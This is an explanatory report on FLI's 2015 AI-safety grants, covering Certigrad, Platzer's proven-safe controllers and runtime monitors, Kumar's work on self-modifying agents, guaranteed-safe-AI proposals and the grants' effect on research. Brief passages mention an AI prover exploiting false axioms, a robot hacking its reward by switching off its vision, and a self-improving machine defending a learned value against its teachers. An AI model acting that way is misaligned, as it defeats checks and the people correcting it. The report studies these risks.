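Certigrad works on stochastic computation graphs. A computation graph is a diagram of a calculation in which each node performs one operation, such as multiplying two matrices, and in a stochastic graph some nodes draw random numbers. To train a model, a program needs the gradient, which describes how the average cost changes as each adjustable number changes. It finds the gradient by backpropagation, working backwards through the graph. The main theorem states that

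E[bprop(*g*, θ, *X*)] = ∇_θ E[cost(*g*, *X*)]

Here *g* is the graph, θ the adjustable numbers, *X* the values at the nodes after one set of random draws, and E the average over all possible draws. The gradient from a single run may be too high or too low, but the average over all possible draws must equal the true gradient.

Suppose the model computes *x* = θ + *z*, where *z* is random with mean 0 and variance 1, and the cost is *x*². The average cost is θ² + 1, so the true gradient is 2θ, or 6 when θ is 3. One run gives 2(3 + *z*), which is 7 if *z* is 0.5 and 5 if *z* is −0.5. A faulty program that always added 0.1 would give 7.1 and 5.1, and both would look plausible. It would violate the theorem because its average would be 6.1 rather than the true 6.

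Selsam and colleagues began the proof before they had a working program. They started with code that always returned zero and filled in each part as they learned from the proof what was missing. The resulting program was simple and slow. They then wrote a faster version that stores intermediate results, and proved that it always gives the same answers. Although the faster version was short, they found two mistakes in it while working on the proof, a conceptual error and a typo.

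While proving the theorem, Selsam and colleagues also found that they had to add conditions to its statement, for instance that every node has a unique name, that the necessary slopes exist and that the averages are finite. They wrote a program to prove automatically that a particular model meets the conditions. They also proved that two standard rewritings used to make gradients less noisy are correct.

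Certigrad's developers compared its speed with that of Google's TensorFlow by using two processor cores to train a model that generates handwritten digits. The training loss fell at the same rate in both, and Certigrad took 7% longer for each pass through the data. The proof does not slow the program down, because Lean checks it once, during development. Most of the running time goes on multiplying matrices, which Certigrad does with Eigen, an optimised library. The test was small, so it gives little evidence about performance on the thousands of specialised chips that train the largest models.

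### What the proof left out

The theorem is about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits. Computers use floating-point numbers, which keep about 16 digits in the usual double-precision format. A computer that adds 1 to 10¹⁶ in this format and then subtracts 10¹⁶ gets 0 instead of 1. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that running the program with floating-point numbers technically invalidates the guarantee. They regard rounding as a separate, well-understood problem that others could in principle handle with proofs too.

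They did not verify Eigen either, so the guarantee holds only if Eigen multiplies matrices correctly. The theorem covers the gradient but not the rest of training, and it does not show that the developer chose a sensible loss function.

Selsam and colleagues also assumed many facts of mathematics as axioms instead of proving them. This saved a great deal of work, but it is risky. The axiom *x*/*x* = 1 looks harmless, yet without the condition that *x* is not 0 it allows

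0 = 0 × 1 = 0 × (0/0) = (0 × 0)/0 = 0/0 = 1

and from 0 = 1 anyone can prove anything. Their first draft deliberately left out some conditions of this kind. They later added them and repaired the proofs, and the program itself did not have to change.

### What Aiken proposed and what FLI's money produced

The Certigrad paper acknowledges FLI grant 2016-158712. The grant was probably Aiken's, because the paper's method matches the one in his abstract, but the paper does not name him, and Liang, one of its three authors, had his own FLI grant. The publication list on FLI's page, mostly papers from 2016, does not include Certigrad. The same page names Selsam among the participants in an April 2016 workshop on self-reference and formal verification, which Kumar also attended.

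| Aiken's plan | What Selsam and colleagues built |
|---|---|
| Proofs for several inference algorithms, including Junction Tree, Gibbs sampling, Mean Field and Loopy Belief Propagation | A proof for stochastic backpropagation, which was not among the four |
| A library of the formal mathematics involved | A library for arrays of numbers and probability distributions, with standard facts as axioms |
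| A system that writes inference algorithms from a model and proves them correct | A system that computes gradients for a model and can rewrite some models automatically |

The four algorithms would have needed four different definitions of correctness. A correct Junction Tree program returns the exact probability, while a correct Gibbs sampler only has to visit each situation with the right frequency in the long run. Backpropagation needed one main theorem, which covers any graph made from Certigrad's building blocks that meets the conditions. Backpropagation was also the more useful choice for deep learning, which depends on it. Because of the change, the grant did not achieve the most ambitious part of Aiken's plan, which was to show that one method of proof works for very different kinds of algorithm.

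### Proof-checked software in 2026

Developers still train large models with software that nobody has proved correct, such as PyTorch, and rely on tests instead. A common test is to change an input slightly and check that the output changes as the gradient predicts. This would catch the mistake with log(1 + eˣ) at almost any input except 0. The test is much weaker for programs with random steps. If the noise in each run is as large as the gradient, detecting a 1% bias with reasonable certainty takes about 90,000 runs.

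Researchers have proved properties of some smaller programs that are hard to test because they use randomness. In 2025 Markus de Medeiros and colleagues published SampCert, a Lean program with proofs that it generates the right random noise for protecting personal data in statistics. Amazon Web Services uses it. In 2024 Yong Kiam Tan and colleagues combined Ermon's kind of guarantee with Aiken's by proving ApproxMC's accuracy guarantee in the theorem prover Isabelle and building a verified checker for the solver's answers in each run. Users of their system don't have to trust the solver, but the constraints still have to be generated randomly.

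Writing proofs has also become easier. Volunteers have built mathlib, a Lean library of well over a million lines that covers integrals and derivatives, so a new Certigrad could prove much of what the original assumed. AI systems now write Lean proofs of competition problems and some research mathematics. Lean suits them well because it rejects any proof with a faulty step, even a convincing one. These advances weaken the main practical objection to Aiken's method, which is the substantial extra work that Selsam and colleagues found it required.

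Certigrad's influence on these developments is uncertain. Lean is older than the grant, and later projects that use it may not have drawn on Certigrad. The clearest link is Selsam, who later helped launch the IMO Grand Challenge, which asked for an AI system that could win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad with proofs that Lean can check.

AI-written proofs also make two of Certigrad's weak points more important. Selsam and colleagues thought that an honest developer was extremely unlikely to exploit a false axiom by accident, but an AI system that searches huge numbers of possible proofs for any that Lean accepts is much more likely to do so. The statement of the theorem also matters more, because someone who asks only for a program whose output is in alphabetical order can receive one that always returns an empty list, along with a valid proof.

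## Can an agent's actions be proved safe in advance?

Platzer and Kumar wanted to prove that an agent's actions would be safe before it took them. Platzer studied machines that move, such as cars and aircraft, so his proofs had to cover the laws of motion as well as the software. Kumar studied hypothetical robots that can rewrite their own programs. Steunebrink, who won a grant in the same round, thought proof was the wrong way to keep a self-improving machine safe and proposed testing it as it grew.

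### Proofs about things that move

In a hybrid system, some quantities change continuously while a computer makes decisions at separate moments. A car's position and speed change smoothly, but its controller might choose between accelerating and braking only once a second, so it cannot correct a bad choice until its next decision.

Suppose a car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) towards a parked lorry. It can accelerate at 2 m/s² or brake at 5 m/s². If the controller accelerates, the car covers 20 + ½ × 2 = 21 m in the next second and reaches 22 m/s. Stopping from that speed takes 22²/(2 × 5) = 48.4 m. The car therefore needs 21 + 48.4 = 69.4 m of clear road to accelerate safely. With only 50 m, it must brake immediately, and it stops in 40 m.

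The same reasoning works with letters. If *v* is the speed, *A* the acceleration, *b* the braking rate, ε the longest time between decisions and *d* the clear road, the car may accelerate only if

*d* ≥ *v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + *v*ε)

With the figures above, the car needs 25.4 m at 10 m/s and 133.4 m at 30 m/s. A proof shows that a car obeying this rule never hits the lorry, for every speed and every positive value of *A*, *b* and ε.

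Platzer developed a language for such proofs called differential dynamic logic. It adds programs to ordinary logic, and the programs can contain differential equations, which describe continuous motion. If α is a program, the formula [α]*P* means that *P* is true after every possible run of α. The theorem about the car has the form

assumptions → [(choose; move)\*] (the car has not passed the lorry)

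where the star means that the car repeats the two steps any number of times.

The proof relies on a condition that stays true throughout, called an invariant. Here it is *v*² ≤ 2*bd*, which means that the car can still stop in time. The proof has three parts:

1. The invariant is true at the start, by assumption.
2. Whenever it is true, the car has not passed the lorry, because *v*² is never negative and so *d* cannot be negative either.
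3. Each round of choosing and moving keeps it true. When the car brakes, every metre reduces *v*² and 2*bd* by the same amount, 2*b*. When it accelerates, the rule for *d* ensures that the invariant still holds at the end of the interval, and at any earlier moment the car is slower and farther away.

It follows that the invariant holds after any number of rounds, so the proof covers a journey of any length.

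Platzer's group built the theorem prover KeYmaera X for this logic. A core of roughly 1,700 lines of code checks every proof step, so a mistake in the much larger software that searches for proofs cannot produce a false theorem. But the core passes purely arithmetic questions, such as whether one polynomial is always larger than another, to outside programs that users also have to trust.

### What Platzer's grant produced

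Platzer's team had already used the older KeYmaera on ACAS X, which warns pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. Engineers had computed its advice in advance by optimisation and stored it in large tables. In 2015, Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, Platzer and colleagues proved which advice was safe under stated assumptions about how pilots respond, then compared their results with the real tables and found conflicts. This much work could be justified for a system meant for aircraft worldwide, but not for most products.

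The grant paid for ways to make such proofs faster. According to Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Andre Platzer* (2016), the ACAS X study suggested that two techniques were crucial for large systems. Contextual equivalence lets a user replace *P* with an equivalent *Q* inside a long formula without taking the whole formula apart. Monotonicity allows a similar step when *P* only implies *Q*. The team added both to KeYmaera X and tried them on parts of the existing ACAS X proof.

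The grant also supported the first public release of the KeYmaera X source code and several later versions. Platzer used the prover in his undergraduate course and improved it after watching students struggle with it. He invited experts from industry to judge the students' final projects.

The Future of Life Institute lists one paper for the grant, Fulton and Platzer's *A Logic of Proofs for Differential Dynamic Logic* (2016). Their logic turns a proof into an object, whereas a prover normally reports only that it has found one. In this logic, *e* : φ means "*e* is a proof of φ", and there are rules for combining proofs. For instance, if *e* proves that φ implies ψ, and *d* proves φ, their combination proves ψ. A separate, simpler program can recheck the object, so a buyer does not have to trust the software that found the proof. Fulton presented the paper in January 2016, four months after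 the grants began, so he and Platzer had probably started the work before the grant.

Revathi Kumar's page also describes proof objects as lasting explanations of why engineers believe a system is safe. They are explanations only in a limited sense. A proof object lists exactly which assumptions and rules the proof used, which helps an investigator after an accident. But it may contain thousands of steps, and a passenger would learn more from the sentence "the car always keeps enough room to stop".

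During the first year, the team worked mostly on the prover, not on AI. For the second, it planned to model AI-based controllers, automate more of their proofs and turn verified models into code for real machines.

### A learner with a proven limit

Fulton and Platzer addressed AI directly in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (2018). The paper is not on FLI's list of the programme's early results, so it is safer to treat it as later work than as an output of the grant.

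A reinforcement learner improves by trial and error, so it could crash a real car while learning. Fulton and Platzer restrict the learner to actions permitted by a monitor, a small program derived from the proven model. For the car above, the monitor checks whether *d* satisfies the inequality. If the learner tries to accelerate while travelling at 20 m/s with 60 m of clear road, the monitor blocks the action because 69.4 is more than 60. With 80 m, the learner may accelerate or brake, and it can learn which gives a smoother or faster journey.

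A theorem shows that the system stays safe during and after training, as long as the model is accurate. The theorem covers every action the monitor allows, so nobody has to understand what the learner has learned. The tests used a simple simulation of adaptive cruise control, so they are not evidence about driving in traffic.

The guarantee depends on the braking rate being correct. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², the monitor still permits acceleration at 20 m/s with 70 m of clear road. One second later, the car is travelling at 22 m/s with 49 m left, but it needs 80.7 m to stop. It hits the lorry at nearly 14 m/s, or about 50 km/h. The proof is still valid, but it assumes stronger braking than the car has on the wet road.

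Fulton and Platzer therefore used a second monitor, which compares the car's actual behaviour with the model's prediction. In the first tenth of a second of braking, the model predicts that the car will lose 0.5 m/s, but it loses only 0.3 m/s, so the monitor detects that the model is wrong. The learner then stops trying to drive efficiently and looks for actions that bring the car back to conditions the model describes. This may limit the damage, but there is no guarantee that it will, and in the example the warning comes too late to prevent a collision.

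In 2019 they offered a partial remedy in *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning*. Engineers provide several models, and the learner takes only actions that are safe under every model that still fits the observations. If the engineers supply one model for a dry road and one for a wet road, a car travelling at 20 m/s must have 101.7 m ahead of it before it accelerates. Once it has braked and measured the road's grip, it can discard one model, but until then it must drive more slowly. The method doesn't solve Dietterich's problem of the "unknown unknowns", because it protects only against conditions that somebody thought to include. Neither model would be accurate on black ice, for example.

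Another weakness is that the monitor takes the distance *d* as given. If a camera fails to detect the lorry, the monitor's calculation will be correct but based on the wrong distance. Under Platzer's approach, the hardest question becomes how accurate the sensors and the model are, rather than how the learner will behave. Engineers can at least measure that accuracy.

The method has since been applied to neural networks. In 2024 Samuel Teuber, Stefan Mitsch and Platzer used a proof in differential dynamic logic to derive the conditions a network must meet, then used other software to check whether the network met them. On a standard aircraft collision-avoidance test problem, they proved that the networks were safe for unlimited time in two scenarios and listed the regions where the networks were unsafe in others. Networks for such tasks are far smaller than the language models of 2026.

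### Why an agent has trouble trusting its successor

Kumar's problem arises when the agent itself has to supply the proof. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove, using a fixed set of axioms and rules *T*, that the action is safe. It considers building a faster successor that will also use *T* and follow the same policy. The agent can't work out in advance everything the successor will do. If it could, the successor would be of little use. It knows only that the successor will have a proof of safety for each action.

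Write □φ for "*T* proves φ". To conclude that the successor's action *a* is safe, the agent needs the principle

□safe(*a*) → safe(*a*)

This principle means that if *T* proves the action safe, the action is safe. The logician Martin Löb published a theorem in 1955 showing that if *T* proves □φ → φ, then *T* already proves φ. The agent can therefore have the principle for action *a* only if it can prove that *a* is safe without relying on the successor. An agent that had the principle for every statement could prove every statement, including 0 = 1, so its safety proofs would be worthless.

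The argument uses the self-referential sentence ψ, "If *T* proves this sentence, then φ", and assumes that *T* proves □φ → φ.

1. Suppose that *T* proves ψ. Then *T* can also prove that it has proved ψ, by checking the proof. Together these give φ. So if *T* proves ψ, it proves φ.
2. *T* can carry out the reasoning in step 1, so it proves □ψ → □φ.
3. By assumption *T* proves □φ → φ, so it also proves □ψ → φ.
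4. But □ψ → φ is just what ψ states, so *T* has proved ψ.
5. By step 1, *T* proves φ.

If φ is the false statement 0 = 1, the result is Gödel's theorem that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency.

*Applying Formal Verification to Reflective Reasoning* (Kumar and Fallenstein, 2017) describes two partial solutions. Benja Fallenstein was a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and held a separate FLI grant. One solution is descending trust, in which each agent uses a slightly weaker proof system than its predecessor. System *T*₁₀₀ can prove that whatever *T*₉₉ proves is true, *T*₉₉ can do the same for *T*₉₈, and so on. Löb's theorem permits this because no system proves its own reliability. But the chain ends after 100 generations, and each successor can prove less than the agent that built it, whereas self-improvement should make successors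 more capable.

In model polymorphism, the agent replaces the numbered levels with an unspecified level κ. A system at level κ + 1 can trust proofs made at level κ. Because each proof is written for an arbitrary κ, the designer does not have to fix the number of generations in advance. This requires a stronger mathematical assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar (2015), in *Proof-producing reflection for HOL*, assume an infinite hierarchy of "large cardinals", infinite sets so big that the usual axioms of mathematics cannot prove they exist.

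### What Kumar built

Fallenstein and Kumar's 2015 paper prepared the way for the grant. They worked in HOL4, a theorem prover for higher-order logic (HOL). Assuming one large cardinal, they built a mathematical model of HOL inside HOL and made sure that each statement meant the same inside the model as outside it. Anything provable in HOL is true in the model, and therefore true outside it. This gives the principle "if φ is provable, then φ" without contradicting Löb's theorem, because the outer system has an assumption that the inner one lacks.

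MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports that the work met difficulties that earlier theory had not revealed. The most important came from HOL's polymorphism, which lets one theorem cover many types of object, such as lists of numbers and lists of words. The FLI grant was to pay for the next stage, toy agents inside the prover. The software for the first stage, *hol-reflection*, also includes an acknowledgement of an FLI grant, probably Kumar's, although the paper appeared before the grants began.

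The agents were to operate in Botworld, a grid on which robots can build, inspect, destroy and reprogram one another. MIRI had designed it because traditional models separate an agent from its environment, while a real self-modifying agent is part of the world it changes. Kumar and Fallenstein wanted a robot that could turn itself into another provably safe robot of the same general design. "Safe" could mean, for example, that a certain robot is never destroyed.

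In their design, a *suggester*, which may be complicated and untrustworthy, proposes a command along with a proof that the command is no worse than a default. A simple *verifier* checks the proof. If the proof is valid, the robot carries out the command, and otherwise it takes the default action. This closely resembles Platzer's arrangement, with the learner as suggester, the monitor as verifier and braking as the default. The main difference is that Platzer's engineers prove their theorem once, in advance, whereas Kumar's robot needs a new proof for each command, including a command to rewrite itself.

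Kumar and Fallenstein's slides for a conference in January 2017 show how far they had got.

| Part of the work | State in January 2017 |
|---|---|
| CakeML, the verified compiler | Available |
| Description of Botworld in the prover | Done |
| Design of the suggester and verifier | Done |
| Library for model polymorphism | In progress |
| Candle, a theorem prover that can verify itself | In progress |
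| Proof that the design is correct | Partly done |
| A self-improving robot | Not built |

One obstacle was that a suggester's proof about Botworld had to contain the robot's own copy of Botworld, a definition of what the robot values and the machinery of model polymorphism. The software's running time grew faster than the number of definitions, so a realistic example was too slow. Another obstacle was getting the robot's main program to run the suggester. Kumar and Fallenstein copied the suggester's code into the main program. The alternative was a command that runs any program it is given, but researchers were still working out how to prove things about such commands. Kumar estimated that finishing the robot would take four person-years, on top of more than 25 already spent on the underlying tools. If a researcher costs $75,000 a year, his grant of $36,750 would have covered about six months.

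Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Ramana Kumar* (2016) lists workshops but no publications. The project's proposal, though, aimed to find out how hard such an agent is to build, and by that standard it partly succeeded. Some of the tools survived. CakeML's website now describes Candle as a verified version of HOL Light, another theorem prover, but lists only British and Swedish funders, not FLI.

The Löb obstacle has not yet appeared in practice. Companies now use AI systems to help build the next generation, but they train and test each successor, and neither they nor the systems require a proof before accepting it. Mathematicians also trust their axioms without proving them consistent, so a designer might give an agent a similar kind of trust. A 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, which FLI lists among the programme's outputs, describes one version, a reasoner that assigns probabilities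 to mathematical statements and can come to trust its own future judgements. Kumar and Fallenstein named supporting this kind of reasoning as a goal for later designs.

### Steunebrink's alternative

Steunebrink would have seen the difficulty of Kumar's project as a reason to do something else. His first objection to proof was that it relies on idealised assumptions. "We cannot accurately describe the environment in all its complexity", he says in an interview on the same page as Revathi Kumar's *AI Researcher Bas Steunebrink* (2016). His second was the trouble with trusting successors. His third, given in Revathi Kumar's article, is that finding a worthwhile change that is also provably beneficial takes either great foresight or a search too large to complete.

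His alternative, experience-based AI, starts with a small program called a seed. The machine makes small, reversible changes to itself without first reasoning about whether they are good, and phases each one in gradually as experience supports it. For example, a household robot with a new rule for gripping glasses would try it on a few plastic cups, then use it more widely if the grip held or delete it if the cups fell.

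Human teachers supervise this growth. Steunebrink and his colleagues were working on a curriculum setting out what to teach and in what order, with tests to decide whether to move on, repeat the lesson or redesign the machine. The machine is weak at first, so people can correct it before it becomes dangerous. Steunebrink also wanted ethical values to become constraints that the machine would protect against interference. However, a machine that had learned the wrong value would protect it just as firmly, even from its teachers.

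The page credits the project with 2016 papers on growing self-improving systems, on understanding and on a theory of tasks. It also lists a 2013 technical report, which predates the 2015 grant and presumably describes the project's starting approach. Steunebrink continued in this direction. In *The Holon System*, Steunebrink, Swan and Nivel (2022) reject both the view that large language models will soon lead to general intelligence and the view that general intelligence is impossible.

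A supporter of proof can answer each of his objections. Testing also rests on an idealised assumption, that the future will resemble the tests. A proof's assumptions are at least explicit, so a monitor like Fulton and Platzer's can check them while the machine is running. Löb's theorem restricts what a system can prove about itself, but engineers can still prove things about a car's controller. An untrusted program can search for good changes, because checking a proof is usually much easier than finding one.

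Rare disasters are also hard to rule out by testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a machine fails less than once in a million uses would take about three million independent tests without a failure. The risk from small software changes can also add up, and undoing a change does not reverse damage it has already caused, such as a crash. If each change has a 0.1% chance of doing harm that the tests miss, there is a 63% chance that at least one of 1,000 changes is harmful.

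Steunebrink's first objection is nevertheless the hardest to answer, and Kumar and Fallenstein partly agreed with it. They wrote in their slides, "Proofs are premature: specifications for AI still unclear". They chose to study self-reference because it was one area where formal methods could already help. Engineers can also combine the two approaches. In the braking example, they could measure the braking rate by testing and then use a proof to cover every speed.

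### Guaranteed safe AI

In 2024, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, by David Dalrymple, Joar Skalse and colleagues, proposed using this combination for much more powerful systems. Russell and Tegmark, who had both helped to write FLI's research priorities, were among the co-authors. The proposal has three parts. A world model describes how the AI system's actions affect the world, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification within the model. The proof may be about a probability, for example that the chance of harm over a year is below one in a million.

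The same year, the British government's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) adopted a similar idea. Its *Mathematics and modelling are the keys we need* (2024) sets out the case, and a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI followed, with Dalrymple as its first director. The programme planned to use advanced AI to help build the models and proofs. A "gatekeeper" would then let an AI system act, for example to run an electricity grid, only if a proof showed that its actions stayed within agreed limits. Kumar's suggester and verifier had the same structure on a much smaller scale.

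Critics concentrate on the world model. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that a proof is about symbols and not about the physical world, and that the threats people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, are too complicated to model well enough. A simple bound shows how much this matters:

chance of harm ≤ chance of harm in the model + chance that the model is wrong in a way that matters

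If the proof puts the first term at one in a million but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the total bound is about 1%, and a better proof would barely change it. A capable AI system may also make the second term larger, because a planner that searches for the best result in the model tends to find the places where the model is wrong, as in the example of Dietterich's lorry on the bridge.

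Supporters reply that a model can allow for a range of possibilities instead of being exact, and the proof then covers the whole range. A model of a car, for example, can include the worst braking rate its engineers think plausible. Operators can also monitor the model and switch to a simple backup when its predictions fail. These methods work best in limited settings with well-understood physics. For a general assistant that talks to millions of people, the model would have to allow for everything they might do with its advice, which would probably rule out most useful answers.

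By 2026 the proposal had made more headway with software than with the physical world, because a program's specification can often be written down in full and the world model is mostly the computer itself. *A chat with Byron Cook on automated reasoning and trust* (2026), published on All Things Distributed, the blog of Amazon's chief technology officer, reports that Cook's team has proved the correctness of the company's software for authorising access, encrypting data and separating customers' virtual machines. The team is now extending these methods, and the blog gives the example of an AI agent that must follow the rules on the financial transactions it handles. This is a company's account of its own work. The example is also a favourable one, because a rule such as "no payment above $10,000 without approval" refers only to records the system already holds.

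Others want to check code written by AI. Imperial College London's *Logos Research plans to make AI reasoning trustworthy in high-stakes environments* describes a system in which an AI model writes code using a Lean library, and a separate layer checks the code and sends it back for another attempt if it is faulty. Atlas Computing's *The Opportunity for AI and Formal Verification* argues that proof has been too expensive for all but the simplest or most critical parts of infrastructure, and that AI could spread its use within years instead of decades. Cheaper proofs would remove much of the effort that Platzer hoped to reduce with his grant, but engineers would still have to choose the right model and specification.

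No leading general-purpose AI system in 2026 comes with a proof that its actions are safe. Developers cannot yet state the theorem they would need to prove, because they have neither an agreed definition of harm nor a model of the people who use these systems. Dalrymple and colleagues accept that both are hard research problems and expect progress in stages, starting with partial models and modest guarantees. It is therefore fair to test their proposal on a power grid or a delivery robot before a general assistant.

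## Did the grants change what was studied and funded?

Open Philanthropy reviewed the programme in April 2017, a year and a half after the projects began. Its staff had seen the round mainly as a way to build the field of AI safety, and they admitted that this made success hard to measure.

FLI reported that grantees had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and had organised or attended 87 workshops, and Open Philanthropy repeated these figures. The number of papers is probably too high. FLI's publication list has 43 entries, but several are working papers, and one is a technical report from 2013, two years before the first grant. Judging by authors and subjects, ten of the entries come from the nine reliability projects: four from Ermon's, two each from Liang's and Ziebart's, and one each from Dietterich's and Platzer's. Those ten make up 23% of the list, and the nine projects received about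 21% of the grant money.

### Open Philanthropy's verdict

The reviewers sorted most of the 37 awards into groups, mostly without naming them, to avoid damaging anyone's reputation.

| Awards | Open Philanthropy's view in 2017 |
|---|---|
| 4 | Particularly likely to help the field grow |
| 9 | Promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and unlikely to have happened without the round |
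| 6 | Policy and strategy projects, at least some of which might have happened anyway |
| 8 | Grants within the effective altruism movement, whose recipients might well have done similar work anyway |
| 2 | Grants to the Center for Applied Rationality and its summer programme, likely to be valuable |

The review's ratings cover 29 projects and leave out the other eight. The review does not show how the reliability projects were rated. Dewey had little confidence in the ratings because nobody had evaluated the projects in depth.

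Open Philanthropy looked more closely at the eight projects that had been below the funding line when it decided to contribute. Based on first-year reports, which the grantees wrote themselves, it said six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected. It gave no such figures for the other 29 awards, so readers cannot tell whether the eight did worse than the rest.

The low budgets, often around $60,000 a year, surprised the reviewers. They also drew a minor lesson from FLI's use of successive one-year grants, because feedback from some grantees suggested that longer grants would make planning and hiring easier. A professor who cannot promise a student three years of support is less likely to start work on a new subject.

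In the review's main lesson, staff said they had become somewhat more concerned about proposals that named a safety problem but would in practice "continue other work that the researchers would have carried out anyway". They did not say which proposals they meant.

### Did the nine change subject?

The worry is that a researcher kept to an old subject and would have done the same work without the grant. Publications can show the first, but the second is much harder to establish.

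The table tests the first claim. Its second column includes only work that FLI lists or credits to the grant, or that acknowledges FLI funding.

| Leader | Work tied to FLI's money | Nearest earlier work | Change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ermon | Theory of short random constraints, a repair for mean field | His hashing papers of 2013 and 2014 | Small |
| Platzer | Proof objects, a faster KeYmaera X | The older KeYmaera and the ACAS X study | Small |
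| Rubinstein | A demonstration that fooled a face recogniser | Attacks on spam filters and network monitors | Small |
| Ziebart | Worst-case regression, a new loss for classifiers | His worst-case classifier of 2014 | Small |
| Dietterich | Theory of rare patterns, alarm thresholds, probably the corruption benchmark | His group's tests of anomaly detectors | Moderate |
| Aiken | Probably Certigrad | Automatic analysis of ordinary programs | Large |
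| Kumar | A design for self-modifying agents | Verified compilers | Large |
| Li | A detector for adversarial examples | Object recognition | Large |
| Liang | Error estimates without labels, unanimous prediction, a bound on poisoning | Translating questions into database queries | Large |

Four of the nine grantees largely continued their earlier work, four started something new, and Dietterich did some of each. The four who continued wrote seven of the ten early papers on FLI's list, and the four who started something new wrote two. Work already under way was more likely to appear on such an early list. For example, a paper by Hsu and colleagues in Ermon's group was online in October 2015, a month after the grants began.

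A grantee's change of subject does not prove that the grant caused it. Kumar had started working on self-reference with Fallenstein before his grant began. Li's project summary cites recent studies of adversarial examples, so he was following a topic that was already attracting attention.

A grant that continued existing research was not necessarily wasted. Zhao and colleagues settled a question that Ermon's 2014 paper had left open, and the result is just as useful whether or not its subject was new. The main question for the funder is whether someone else would have paid for the work. In 2015 Open Philanthropy thought it fairly likely that some of the winners would have found money elsewhere, but far from clear that most would.

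FLI wanted its money "to complement, not supplement, conventional funding". Ziebart's project conflicts most clearly with this aim. NSF, a conventional funder, had paid for the 2014 paper whose method he proposed to extend, and would plausibly have paid for the next step too.

Several of the papers acknowledge an FLI grant, but that doesn't show how much of the work the grant paid for. The budgets give a better indication. If the nine projects ran for three years, they received an average of about $52,000 a year each, which is less than Open Philanthropy expected one graduate student to cost. Most of the laboratories must have relied on other money for salaries and equipment, but the lists of other funding that finalists submitted are not public.

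### How much money it takes to move a scientist

The economist Kyle Myers measured how readily researchers change direction for money. He studied the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, which sometimes invites proposals on a narrow topic. He explains in LSE's *Scientist led or mission oriented* (2019) that the NIH sets aside roughly $2–3 million in such cases. Myers compared each topic with the previous work of the scientists deciding whether to apply.

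Myers (2020), in *The Elasticity of Science*, concluded that persuading a scientist to work on even marginally different topics takes a lot of money. The American Economic Association, which published the paper, explains that the sum on offer and the topic's similarity to a scientist's existing work both affect who applies, but similarity matters much more. According to the abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), shifting a scientist's topic by one standard deviation, which Myers called a qualitatively small difference, required four times the usual funds, or an extra $1 million a year.

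Liang's grant, the largest of the nine, was worth about a quarter of that over its whole life. Only 37 of the 300 applicants won awards, so applying in February 2015 for a reliability grant of average size had an expected value of about $19,000. If scientists in all fields behaved like those at NIH, FLI could have persuaded hardly anyone to change topics, and its applicants would have been people whose work was already close to what the call covered.

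The comparison probably exaggerates the difficulty of changing subject. A biologist who does so may need new animals, instruments and technicians, while a computer scientist may need only some new mathematics and an interested student. FLI's call was also much broader than a typical NIH topic, so applicants did not have to change their research as much to fit it.

The four who changed subject may have been able to do so on small grants by relying on students. Steinhardt, who led the work on poisoning, and Selsam, who led the work on Certigrad, were doctoral students at Stanford. Students have no long record in another subject to leave behind, so the switching cost that Myers measured is low for them. If this explanation is right, the grants changed what laboratories worked on mainly by influencing their newest members.

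Myers also found that the scientists who responded to targeted calls seemed to be more productive, which may more than make up for the extra cost. FLI's round attracted the president of the AAAI and several leading young professors, so its main benefit may have been to bring strong researchers into AI safety, even if each changed direction only a little.

### The workshop of June 2016

Claims that the grants influenced the wider field vary in strength. For some, records show money or people moving from the programme to the result. Others are plausible because the timing and content fit, and a few rely only on the word of someone involved.

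The best documented effect is a series of workshops. "Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild" took place in New York on 23 June 2016, as part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). Its organisers were Steinhardt, Dietterich, Liang, Andrew Critch and Jessica Taylor of MIRI, and Adrian Weller of Cambridge. Steinhardt (2016), in *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*, invited papers on three subjects:

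- robustness to new or hostile inputs, including how to act cautiously once a system has identified a bad input
- adaptation to large changes, even where the training data and the data in use do not overlap at all
- monitoring, so that people can judge for themselves whether a system still works and can step in if it does not.

FLI lists the event among the workshops it funded, and Open Philanthropy confirms that the programme supported it. Both the mainstream academics and the MIRI researchers on the organising team had ties to FLI grants. It was unusual for these two groups to work together in 2016, when MIRI worked mostly outside the main machine learning conferences.

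According to an unsigned report on FLI's page, the workshop's talks covered attacks on training and test data, reinforcement learning that accounts for risk, and proofs that a learned policy meets a formal specification. Its writer judged that "a research community is coalescing nicely around these questions". The writer was probably Dietterich, because the report beside it describes a talk on bird migration and invasive species that matches one he gave in New York that January. Open Philanthropy also thought the workshop had helped the field, but disclosed that Steinhardt was one of its technical advisers. Both judgements come from people close to the workshop, so its effect on the field is asserted but not documented.

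The workshop continued with a second edition at the NIPS conference in December 2016, which had 29 papers according to CSER's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild*. The call for the *NIPS workshop on Reliable Machine Learning* lists a new session on how a system can learn what its users value, and acknowledges Open Philanthropy's support. ICML's *Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild* describes another edition in 2017. By then the organisers included people without FLI grants, such as David Duvenaud of Toronto, who had joined for the second edition.

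### *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), by six researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, was published in the month of the first workshop. It defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of a real system. It describes five kinds of safety problem that machine learning researchers could start work on at once, and illustrates them with an imaginary office-cleaning robot. The last column of the table gives the nearest FLI projects.

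| Problem | What the robot might do | Nearest FLI projects |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | Knock over a vase because that is quicker | Weld |
| Reward hacking | Switch off its vision so that it finds no mess | Russell |
| Scalable oversight | Throw away a phone because it cannot ask about every object | Christiano |
| Safe exploration | Try a wet mop in an electrical socket | Dietterich |
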